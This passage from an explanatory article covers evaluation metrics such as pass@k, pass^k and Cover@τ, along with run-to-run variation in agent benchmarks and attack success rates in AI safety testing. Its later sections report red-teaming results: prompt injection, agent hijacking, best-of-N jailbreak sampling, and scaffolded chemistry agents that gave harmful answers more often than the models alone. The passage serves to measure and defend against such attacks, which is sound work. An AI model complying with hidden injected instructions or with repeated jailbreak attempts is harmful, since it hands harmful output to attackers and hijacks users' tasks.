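| KL-Cov | 58.6 | 62.0 | 56.3 |
| PPO | 57.9 | 60.0 | 55.7 |

GRPO leads on pass@1 and at the low threshold but is last of the three at the high threshold. Cover@τ also adds detail to the dispute about crossings. On probability questions unlike those in training, the untrained model was well ahead on pass@k at large k, but its Cover@τ fell sharply by τ = 0.025. Much of its advantage therefore came from problems that it solved in fewer than one in 40 attempts.

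Cover@τ is harder to estimate than pass@k because a small error in a task's estimated success rate can move the task across the threshold τ. With 20 attempts, a task whose true success probability is 0.15 has a 35% chance of showing a success rate of at least 0.2. Cover@τ also has no unbiased estimator, because a finite number of attempts allows unbiased estimates only of polynomials in the success probability p, such as the pass@k formula.

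### Agreement between rankings

*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) compares 72 ways of ranking 20 models. Each model attempted every question 80 times in four mathematics competitions of 30 questions each. The paper measures agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

With all 80 attempts, the methods' rankings had an average agreement of 0.93 to 0.95 with the ranking by mean accuracy, depending on the competition. Between 19 and 34 methods gave exactly the same order as mean accuracy. The lowest agreement, from 0.68 to 0.79, came from a few methods such as certain voting rules and scores that weight questions by difficulty.

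Pass@2 had an agreement of 0.937 on HMMT'25, the hardest of the four competitions, so about 6 of the 190 pairs among the 20 models were in a different order. Using few attempts changed the rankings more. With one attempt per question, even the best method on HMMT'25 had an average agreement of only 0.79 with the full ranking, or about 20 pairs in a different order.

The close match for pass@2 is not surprising, since pass@2 depends only on the average success probability and its variance across tasks. Rankings by pass@100 could differ much more from rankings by mean accuracy, because differences in pass@100 come almost entirely from tasks that the models rarely solve.

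## Pass^k: success in every one of several attempts

Pass^k is the probability that an AI system succeeds at a task in all of k attempts, averaged over the tasks in a benchmark. Evaluators use it to measure how consistently an agent performs, whereas pass@k measures whether at least one attempt succeeds. Raising the average success rate to the power k gives a lower figure than pass^k whenever tasks differ in difficulty. For example, an agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails the rest has a pass^8 of 0.80, but raising its average success rate to the eighth power gives 0.17.

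### Customer service and τ-bench

A programmer can ask a model for ten versions of a function and keep the one that passes the tests. An agent handling a customer's refund request usually gets one attempt, and no automatic test shows whether it followed the company's rules. The company also receives the same request many times and needs the agent to handle it correctly every time.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for this setting. In the benchmark, an agent talks to a customer played by a language model, follows a written policy and uses tools to change a database. The evaluation compares the database at the end of the conversation with the correct final state. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

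If attempts are independent and the per-task success probability is p, then pass^k for that task is p^k. After n attempts with c successes, the unbiased estimate is

estimate of pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The estimate of pass^k is the share of possible sets of k attempts that contain only successes. If two of four attempts succeed, one of the six possible pairs contains only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is about 0.17.

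Using (c/n)^k instead would give 0.25. This shortcut is biased, as it is for pass@k, but here it is too high on average because x^k is convex. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces the Thinkingbox benchmark of business tasks, uses the shortcut with 20 attempts per task. With that many attempts, the shortcut averages 0.048 for a task with p = 0.5, where the true pass^5 is 0.031, and 0.62 for a task with p = 0.9, where it is 0.59. The bias grows as the number of attempts falls, so an agent tested with fewer attempts looks more consistent on average.

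### Concentrated and scattered failures

For N tasks with success probabilities pᵢ and average p̄, the two orders are:

- transform first (pass^k): T = (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ^k
- average first: S = p̄^k

By Jensen's inequality, T is never below S. For pass@k, the inequality is reversed. The table compares two models at k = 8.

| | Success probability | Average | Average first | Transform first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
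| Model A | 0.85 on every task | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Model B | 1 on 80% of tasks, 0 on the rest | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 |

Model A leads if the evaluator averages the success rates across tasks and then raises the result to the kth power. Model B leads by a wide margin if the evaluator raises each task's success rate to the kth power before averaging. The order changes the ranking because A's failures are spread across all tasks, while B's are concentrated on the same fifth of them.

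The average-first figure is the chance of eight successes on eight tasks picked separately at random, such as requests from eight unrelated customers. The transform-first figure is the chance of eight successes in a row on one randomly picked task. A company that wants to hand over a recurring job needs the transform-first figure. If it wants to know the chance of a day without errors across many different jobs, it needs the average-first figure, and A is the better choice.

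For a given average success rate, pass^k can lie anywhere between S and p̄. It equals S if every task has the same success probability, and p̄ if the agent solves each task either always or never. Differences between tasks are enough to produce a large gap between T and S, even if no attempt influences another. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) generally assumes this independence for both pass^k and pass@k.

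At k = 2, the gap is the variance of the success probabilities, as it is for pass@2. Pass^2 therefore adds no information to pass@1 and pass@2, because it always equals 2 × pass@1 − pass@2. At k = 3, there is another useful relation:

pass@3 − pass^3 = 3 × average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

If an evaluator makes exactly three attempts per task, the left side is the share of tasks with one or two successes, so it measures how scattered the failures are.

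### Why more attempts cannot replace more tasks

Milletarì and Kundu calculate the uncertainty of these scores from their hierarchy of scenarios, instances (tasks) and samples (attempts). Suppose an evaluator draws M tasks at random from a large population and makes n attempts at each. Two things then make the average success rate uncertain:

- **Chance within tasks:** the observed rate on one task has variance p(1 − p)/n.
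- **Choice of tasks:** the true success probabilities vary between tasks, with variance τ².

Averaging over M independent tasks divides both variances by M, and the law of total variance adds them:

variance of the average = τ²/M + [average of p(1 − p)] / (nM)

More attempts at the same tasks increase n, which appears only in the second term, so they leave τ²/M unchanged. The table gives the standard error, the square root of this variance, for success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

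| Tasks | Attempts per task | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.112 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 0.068 |
| 20 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.065 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0.025 |

Milletarì and Kundu simulated one such dataset with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each. They estimated a standard error of 0.073 with their formula, but only 0.025 when they treated the 400 attempts as separate tasks. Both calculations gave the same average, so the mistake would not show in the score. The formula also applies at the level of scenarios, whose number limits what an evaluator can conclude about new kinds of business.

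For pass^k, τ² becomes the variance of p^k between tasks, and again more attempts do not reduce it. The variance that comes from the attempts is, for one task,

Σᵣ [C(k, r) C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] × (p^(2k−r) − p^(2k)), summed over r from 1 to k

The bracket is the probability that two randomly chosen sets of k attempts share r attempts. If n = k, the evaluator has only one set, so each task's estimate is either 0 or 1.

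An evaluator needs at least k attempts per task to estimate pass^k this way, which limits how many tasks a fixed number of attempts can cover. With 400 attempts, k = 8 and the same spread of probabilities, the standard error is 0.044 for 50 tasks with 8 attempts each and at least 0.048 for 20 tasks with 20 attempts each, so adding tasks is still better than adding attempts per task in this case.

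These formulas assume that the tasks are independent draws from the population of interest. If the benchmark leaves out a type of request, adding attempts or more tasks of the same types won't show how the agent handles it. Someone who cares only about the tasks in the benchmark can drop the τ²/M term.

### Run-to-run variation

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much a benchmark score varies by chance. They ran three models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two temperature settings. They repeated each of the 12 combinations ten times, making 60,000 attempts in all. The highest and lowest of each combination's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so an apparent improvement of two or three points from single runs may be noise. Scores still varied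 at temperature zero, which should in theory make a model's output repeatable.

The overall score varies much less between runs than the results on individual tasks. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, but it solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% in all five. If every task had a 34.4% chance of success, the standard deviation would be 2.1 points. Heterogeneity makes the overall score more stable because tasks that a model always or never solves add no variation between runs.

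*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate a desktop computer to complete tasks from the benchmark OSWorld. An agent based on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts and about 36% in all ten, so it solved roughly 42% in some attempts but not others. The table compares pass^k with the power of the average for agents in these studies and in τ-bench.

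| Agent and benchmark | k | Success in one attempt (%) | Power of the average (%) | Pass^k (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, τ-bench retail | 8 | 61 | 2 | 25 |
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 34.4 | 0.5 | 15.5 |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 63.5 | 10.3 | 49.1 |
| GPT-5 agent, OSWorld | 3 | 57.6 | 19.1 | 45.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OSWorld | 3 | 70.2 | 34.6 | 61.2 |

In every row, pass^k is well below the average success rate in one attempt but well above that average raised to the kth power, so all of these agents have both kinds of failure.

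The difference can affect rankings. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tested three smaller models with randomness in their output switched off:

| Model | Success in one attempt (%) | Pass^3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 29.3 | 16.6 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 29.0 | 20.5 |
| OpenCUA | 25.9 | 18.0 |

Qwen is first on average success but last on pass^3, although cubing the averages would have kept it first. Its 0.3-point lead over UI-TARS on average success is too small to mean much, but it leads OpenCUA by 3.4 points and still falls behind it on pass^3.

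Some of the inconsistency came from ambiguous instructions. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to state what counts as success, the GPT-5 agent's pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6%, and Claude's from 61.2% to 67.3%. They took the missing details from the programs that grade the tasks. A real user would not have these programs but could clarify the task by answering an agent's questions.

### Gains and losses that cancel

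An average can stay nearly the same while many individual results change. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) took 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, on which five agents already had a recorded score. They ran each agent five more times on every task and sorted the scores into pass, partial credit and fail. The share of tasks whose repeats fell into more than one category ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet each agent's average score over all tasks changed by +0.03 or less from the recorded average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

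Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows how the changes cancelled:

| Recorded result | Tasks with varying repeats | Average change in their score |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 5 | −0.31 |
| Partial credit | 9 | −0.25 |
| Fail | 9 | +0.47 |

These changes add up to about +0.4, or less than 0.01 per task over the 50 tasks. Sediqin and colleagues point out that part of the pattern is automatic. If repeats of a recorded pass vary, some must be worse than a pass, and if repeats of a recorded failure vary, some must be better than a failure. The signs in those two rows are therefore not evidence that the agent got worse at easy tasks and better at hard ones.

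The percentages are uncertain. In a separate set of five repeats on 87 tasks, which included all of the 50, only 25% of Sonnet's tasks varied. The percentages also leave out tasks whose repeats agree with each other but not with the recorded run. This happened in 16 of the 250 combinations of agent and task. In one of them, Gemini 3.6 Flash passed the recorded run but scored zero in all five repeats.

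In the 87-task set, the noise came from a minority of tasks. The standard deviation between repeats was 0.007 for the median task and 0.350 for the tasks that varied. Sonnet passed 19.3% of attempts. If every task had the same 19.3% chance of passing and attempts were independent, Sonnet would be expected to pass all five attempts on about 0.03% of tasks, but it did so on 13.8%. But of the 24 tasks it passed at least once, it passed only 12 every time.

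Newer models' results also vary between runs. Sediqin and colleagues compared five public runs for each of five agents, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks. Each agent had both passes and failures on between 27% and 42% of the tasks. Fable 5.1 passed 43 tasks in its earliest run but failed 21 of them in at least one later run.

Training can also produce gains and losses that partly cancel. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on the 507 Thinkingbox tasks. The model's average success rate rose in all five business scenarios, by 4 to 15 points. Its observed success rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. Many of the small changes are probably noise, but 164 changes were larger than their 95% margins of error, and only about 25 would be expected by chance. Pass@20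 barely changed, while pass^k improved more. This agrees with the evidence from mathematics that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more consistent on problems it could already solve.

### What this means for deployment

A company can work around concentrated failures if it recognises the difficult tasks in advance. It could give its staff the 20% of tasks that model B never solves, and B would make no mistakes on the rest. The company could not do this with model A, because every task has the same 15% chance of failure.

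For A, recognising a failed attempt is more useful. If a check catches every failure and the agent can safely start again, a second attempt raises A's success rate from 85% to 98%, while B's stays at 80%. But if the agent has already sent a payment or deleted a file, a second attempt may not undo the damage. The company cannot tell from the averages of 85% and 80% which remedy would work.

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a clear example of concentrated failure in 13 models. The models were given industrial data-analysis tasks in which an early check determines whether the next analysis is valid. On matched decisions, they were right 92% of the time when they should have continued and 19% of the time when they should have stopped or changed course. If one decision in ten were of the second kind, an agent with these accuracies would be right 85% of the time overall, the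 same as model A.

These failures should often be recognisable. In 174 cases, the agent correctly reported the value that ruled out the next analysis, then ran that analysis anyway. A separate program could read the value and block the analysis. Telling the agents that they were allowed to stop worked less well. The agent that improved most rose from 23% to 79% correct when it should stop, but fell from 82% to 67% when it should continue. The other 12 agents stayed below 50% when they should stop.

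Two agents can fail every attempt on the same number of tasks and still differ in how widely their other failures are spread across tasks. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 models three times each on 199 office and consultation tasks.

| Model | Failed every time (%) | Mixed results (%) | Passed every time, pass^3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.6 | 12.0 | 70.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.1 | 15.1 | 67.8 |
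| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.1 | 25.1 | 57.8 |

Sonnet and Gemini have the same pass@3, but Gemini has mixed results on a quarter of the tasks. If a company excluded the tasks each model never solved, it would still see many more failures from Gemini than from Sonnet.

A measure of variance does not always separate the two kinds of failure. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models three times on each of 396 tasks. They divided the variance of the results on long tasks by the variance on short ones, and interpreted a high ratio as a sign of capability. The ratio was 2.60 for MiniMax M2.5 and 0.26 for Llama 3.1 8B, which failed almost all the long tasks. But a pass-or-fail result with average p̄ has variance p̄(1 − p̄), however the failures are distributed. Applying this formula to the average success rates gives ratios of 2.4 and 0.31, so the measure mostly reflects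 those averages.

It also takes many attempts to establish that an agent always solves a task. An agent with an 86% chance of success on each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding on all 20 of 20 attempts. A perfect record over 20 attempts could therefore come from an agent whose chance of succeeding eight times in a row is only 30%. Milletarì and Kundu warn that the usual standard error estimate is zero after a perfect record, even though the agent may sometimes fail.

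Conditions may also be less stable in use than in the test. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the desktop between attempts, Claude's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. When Ye and colleagues added errors or delays to 60% of tool calls, Claude Opus 4.6's pass@3 on the office tasks fell only from 81% to 77%, but its pass^3 fell from 71% to 57%.

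## Attack success rates in safety testing

Attack success rate (ASR) measures how often attempts to get harmful output from an AI system succeed. Some evaluators report the share of single attempts that produce a harmful answer. Others report the share of harmful requests that produce a harmful answer at least once in k attempts. The choice can reverse which of two models appears safer. A model that complies 1% of the time with every harmful request has an ASR of 1% for one attempt and 63% for 100 attempts. A model that complies half the time with 4% of requests, and never with the rest, has an ASR of 2% for one attempt and 4% for 100.

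### One attempt or a hundred

If pᵢ is the probability that one attempt at harmful request i gets a harmful answer, the single-attempt attack success rate (ASR) is the average of these probabilities, p̄. ASR@k, the rate for k independent attempts, is pass@k with harmful answers counted as successes, so it is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ over all requests.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful answer | 1% on every request | 50% on 4% of requests, 0 on the rest |
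| 1 attempt | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 attempts | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| 4 attempts | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| 100 attempts | 63% | 4.0% |
| 100 attempts, formula applied to the average (average first) | 63% | 87% |

Model A looks safer for up to three attempts, and model B does from the fourth on. Applying the formula to the average rate would miss this change, because it keeps A ahead at any number of attempts. If a model complied in 2% of single attempts, its ASR@100 could be anywhere from 2% to 87%. It is 2% if the model always complies with 2% of requests and never with the others, and 87% if every request has the same 2% chance on each attempt.

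### Which rate suits which threat

In ordinary use, the expected number of harmful answers is the number of harmful requests times the single-attempt ASR. A million harmful requests with the same mix as the test would get about 10,000 harmful answers from A and 20,000 from B, so A is safer. This calculation is linear, so the order of aggregation doesn't matter. The weight given to each type of request still matters, because the mix in a test rarely matches what users send.

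B is safer against a persistent user who wants one particular thing. With 100 attempts, such a user would get it from A in 63% of cases and from B in 4%.

The average-first figure is the chance that at least one of 100 users gets a harmful answer if each tries one randomly chosen request once. A developer who wants to avoid even one incident among many users needs this figure. A is again safer by this measure, at 63% against 87%.

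The relevant k depends on the developer's other defences. If the developer suspends an account after three harmful requests, A is safer even against a persistent user, as long as the user cannot open new accounts.

Concentrated failures are also easier to work around, as in agent deployment, and a developer could block the 4% of requests that B answers. But neither rate measures severity, and B's 4% could include the most dangerous requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, advises evaluators to examine results for individual attack tasks as well as the aggregate, and to test repeated attempts.

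### Published rates for repeated attempts

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. Published figures for these attacks show how far real models are from the uniform case. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to the single-attempt rate.

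| Attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 | Measured ASR | Average first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The two methods nearly agree at ten attempts but differ by 36 points at 100. If the attempts were independent, the whole gap comes from differences between the attack scenarios, and a good share of the scenarios must have had a success probability well below 1% per attempt.

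Attack success can depend as much on the setting as on the number of attempts. According to the news site VentureBeat, Anthropic found no successes in 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. A single rate pooled over both environments would not accurately describe either one.

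Tests by the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, show a similar pattern. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when the institute repeated its attacks. If each attempt had a 57% chance of success on every task, two independent attempts per task would have raised the rate to 82%, so some tasks must have been much harder for the attacker than others.

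Many developers don't publish the data needed for such a comparison. In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies and found that only Anthropic's reported attack success rates for several numbers of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing ASRs. The target quantities behind the two rates must be meaningful to compare (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its target accurately (measurement validity). They ask evaluators to define the target by stating what counts as a harmful answer, what population of requests the test represents, and what resources and access the attacker has. The aggregation rule then determines the formula. They found mismatched comparisons in well-known safety studies, similar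 to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

In one such study, two methods had ASRs of 89% and 31%, but these rates do not show which method is better because they were measured differently. The 89% came from taking 392 responses to each request and selecting the most promising one, while the 31% came from a single response. Selecting the best of 392 is nearly the same as counting a request as a success if any response succeeded, and a request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 responses 98% of the time.

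Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of that study with two Llama 2 models and 100 requests. They tried 49 settings for output randomness and collected 49 responses to each request under each setting. The single-attempt ASR stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the output became more random.

The distribution of per-request rates explains the difference. As randomness increased, the rates spread over more values. Many requests became less likely to succeed, but more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. The average hardly changed, while the number of requests that could succeed at all rose.

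This spreading out differs from an increase in variance. A model with almost no randomness gives nearly the same response every time, so each request succeeds either almost always or almost never. The variance in success rates across requests is then close to the largest possible for a given average, but repeated attempts add little.

The same effect makes some attack methods look more powerful than they are. Chouldechova and colleagues collected 50 responses to each of another study's 160 unmodified requests and found at least one success for 83% of them. The original study's best method had scored 88% with about 50 attempts, although with a different judge. A fair baseline for an attack with 50 attempts is therefore 50 attempts without the attack, but the original study's baseline used only one. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) also pairs each ASR with a baseline, the rate of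 unsafe responses to unmodified requests, and defines both as shares of responses.

Other current studies use "attack success rate" (ASR) for different quantities. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as a success only if it passes k evaluations, so its ASR falls as k rises, while ASR@k rises. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark for AI agents, reports the share of attempts that succeed and adds pass^k. If passing means that the agent resisted the attack, pass^k equals 1 − ASR@k, because the agent passes all k attempts only when no attack succeeds.

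For attacks with several variants, *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes the ASR of the best single variant from the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds. Suppose that one variant succeeds on three of ten requests and another succeeds on three different ones. Averaging over requests and then taking the maximum across variants gives 30%. Taking the maximum for each request and then averaging gives 60%. The second method always gives a figure at least as high as the first. In this example, a developer who fixed only the weaknesses exposed by the best variant would leave half of the vulnerable requests open to attack.

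### Chemistry agents

*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested whether a language model becomes less safe inside a scientific agent. It put 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, alone and with each of five scaffolds. For three ways of phrasing the requests, it ran every combination three times and reported both the average attack success rate (ASR) and the share of requests that got a harmful answer in at least one of the three runs.

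In one comparison, the direction depended on the aggregation rule. The model was GPT-5.6-Luna and the scaffold was STELLA.

| | Average ASR | Harmful answers (of 150) | At least one in three runs | Requests (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 26.7% | 40 | 36% | 18 |
| Model with STELLA | 22.7% | 34 | 40% | 20 |

The agent gave fewer harmful answers than the model alone but spread them over more requests. Requests that succeeded at least once did so in an average of 2.2 of three runs against the model and 1.7 against the agent.

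Neither difference is large enough to show which system is safer. The average rates differ by about one standard error, and the other measure differs by two requests. Still, the same pattern appears in six of the 60 comparisons in the study's tables, where the agent has a lower average ASR but a higher share of requests with at least one harmful answer. None of the 60 has the opposite combination. This would fit with agents behaving less consistently from run to run than the models inside them, though all six differences are small.

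Other findings hold under either aggregation rule. With GPT-5.2 and unmodified requests, the scaffold DrugAgent raised the average ASR from 1.3% to 50% and the share of requests with at least one harmful answer from 2% to 72%. Both increases are alarming. Applying the formula to the 50% average would have given 88% for three attempts, compared with the observed 72%.

### Judge errors over repeated attempts

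Tests with thousands of responses usually rely on an automated judge, often another language model, to decide which answers are harmful. Let a be the true share of harmful answers, t the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result for single attempts:

measured ASR = t·a + f·(1 − a)

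In one example, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates are 46% for the first system, where the judge misses more harmful answers, and 60% for the second, where it makes more false positives. Equal overall accuracy therefore does not show that a judge treats two systems equally.

If t and f are known, an evaluator can solve for the true rate:

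a = (measured ASR − f) / (t − f)

If the judge flags 90% of harmful answers (t) and 4% of harmless ones (f), a measured ASR of 5% corresponds to a true rate of about 1.2%. When harmful answers are rare, most flags can be false even if the judge seldom errs.

Repeated attempts make false positives much more damaging. If a model never gives a harmful answer and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^k, where f is the judge's false positive rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate that a 1% error rate would produce a false success on 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts. After 100 attempts, the figure would be 63%. A perfectly safe model scored by such a judge would therefore have the same results as model A, 1% per attempt and 63% after 100 attempts.

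By contrast, a judge becomes less likely to miss every harmful answer as the number of harmful answers grows. A judge that misses 20% of them has only a 4% chance of missing two in a row, if its misses are independent. Testing a judge on single responses therefore isn't enough if the reported score depends on whether it flags any of 100 responses.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured how much the choice of judge affects the results. They sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, using the default randomness setting of a common program for running models, and evaluated the responses in several ways.

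| Evaluation | One response per request | 100 responses per request |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase from a fixed list | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3 model with written criteria | 0% | 50% |
| Manual inspection | not reported | about 42% |

The 100% means only that every request received at least one response without a listed refusal phrase. Some of the responses the researchers read were incoherent. The manual figure is one person's informal estimate, but it agrees fairly well with the written criteria.

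The zeros in the middle column are weak evidence of safety. If every request had the same chance of success per response, and half of them succeeded at least once in 100 responses, each response would have a 0.7% chance of being harmful. A test with one response to each of 50 requests would then produce no harmful responses 71% of the time.

The choice of judge also reversed rankings of attack methods. Of eight methods, one had the highest success rate under the refusal-phrase rule (96%) and the lowest under the written criteria (2.7%). When the researchers reviewed the 50 final responses this method drew from one model, they found that 31 only restated the request. In another test, one method had a success rate of 64% and a second had 32%. After the researchers changed the number and arrangement of attempts for both, the first method's rate was 16% and the second's was 66%.

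*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with people on 6,642 responses to attacks. People rated 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless. On a balanced selection, the judges were often barely better than chance. The study kept only responses that one automated judge had already flagged. This left out plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the judges' accuracy on all responses would be higher. But the flagged responses are the ones that determine an attack success rate.

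An attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request was affected most. It had the highest reported ASR in one comparison, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that were correct. They recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, ten flags give a 92% chance that at least one response is harmful. The errors may not be independent, though, since a judge can misread every response to the same request in the same way. Adding more judges doesn't reliably help either, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

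### Dependent attempts and unequal numbers of attempts

In adaptive attacks, each attempt builds on the model's previous responses, which violates the ASR@k formula's assumption that attempts are independent. An attacker can do better than the formula predicts by learning from failures, or worse by repeating a failed approach.

*Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, therefore counts a whole adaptive sequence as one trial with a fixed budget. Lee and colleagues treated their adaptive attack similarly, judging the three best attempts from one search per request. The attack succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-5.5 alone and on 38% to 60% with the scaffolds. They ran each search only once because of the cost, so the variation between searches is unknown, though it could hardly explain a difference of that size.

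When requests receive different numbers of attempts, the success rate also depends on how the attempts are averaged. *Cortex* distinguishes an attempt-pooled rate, the total number of successes divided by the total number of attempts, from a case-weighted rate, the average of each request's success rate. Suppose an attacker who stops at the first success succeeds immediately on one request and gives up on another after 99 failures. The pooled rate is 1%, the case-weighted rate is 50%, and half of the requests succeeded at least once. Stopping early gives resistant requests most of the weight in the pooled rate, which makes the model look safer.

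Pooling also makes the result look too precise, as it does with repeated attempts at the same task in agent benchmarks. To estimate the uncertainty, *Cortex* resamples whole requests with all their attempts and recalculates the rate each time.

CAISI helped to analyse a public competition in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models. Contestants in such competitions choose their targets and can repeat whatever works, so the share of successful attempts depends on their strategy as well as on the models.

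### From small tests to deployment

If n independent attempts to get a harmful answer all fail, the success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This upper limit is 1.5% for 200 attempts and 0.05% for 6,000. It applies only to attempts like those in the test. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) warned that 6,000 failed attempts at prompt injection did not guarantee safety against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

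Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, concluded that about three responses per request reveal most of the observable harmful behaviour. However, they tested very small models and took at most five responses per request, so their data could not show a rise between five and 100 responses, which Nguyen and colleagues' results allow for. They also found that estimates became less stable as harmful answers became rarer.

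Predicting the result of many attempts requires an estimate of the requests with very low success probabilities. Putting each request's observed success rate into the formula gives a figure that is usually too low, because a request with no success in 100 attempts gets a probability of zero and so can never succeed. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead fit a beta distribution to the success probabilities. As with pass@k, such a distribution implies that the share of requests with no success falls as a power of the number of attempts. With n attempts in the test and K in the forecast, their best method uses

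forecast ASR@K = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/K)^α

The exponent α comes from the fitted distribution. If 70% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the share with no success falls from 30% to 12% at 1,000 attempts, so the forecast success rate is 88%.

The tests covered 159 harmful requests, three attacks, two models and two judges. With 100 attempts per request, the method predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.7 points, compared with 12.0 points for predictions based on the observed success rates. In one comparison, the attack with the lower success rate on a single attempt had the higher rate when both were allowed 15 attempts, the same kind of reversal as between models A and B.

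The forecast predicts what the judge will flag, which may differ from what is harmful. For one attack on Llama 3.1-8B, ASR@1000 was 98% according to one judge and 88% according to the other. A judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers would flag at least one of 1,000 harmless answers 63% of the time. An extrapolation can therefore be accurate and still count the judge's mistakes as successful attacks. The distribution is also fitted to one combination of requests, attack, model and judge, and may not hold for another.

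Deployment adds new requests as well as more attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define aggregate risk as the chance of at least one harmful answer when n requests each receive a single response:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If n requests are drawn independently at random, the probability that at least one obtains a harmful answer is 1 − (1 − p̄)^n, the average-first formula, where p̄ is the average success rate per request. This probability depends on the success rates only through their average, but rare requests can determine that average. Suppose one request in 10,000 always obtains a harmful answer and the others never do. A test with 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of missing all such requests, however many times the evaluator repeats each one. A deployment with 100,000 requests would produce about ten harmful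 answers.

To predict the most dangerous requests, Jones and colleagues measured each request's probability of a harmful answer, even when a typical response was harmless. They found that among the riskiest requests, the negative logarithm of this probability shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. For example, if the riskiest request in 100 has a probability of 0.1% and the riskiest in 1,000 has 1%, the negative logarithm falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. Applying this factor twice more gives forecasts of 4.6% for the riskiest request in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000.

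Tests of this method used requests for dangerous information and four Claude models that are now old. Of the forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the risk for 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to tell a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to rank two similar models. The method underestimated the riskiest request's probability in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits one curve to all the requests.

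The method uses only the ten riskiest requests in the test, so a different sample can change the forecast considerably. It also assumes that users of the deployed model will send the same kinds of requests as in the test and will not adapt to its answers.

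## Time horizons of AI agents

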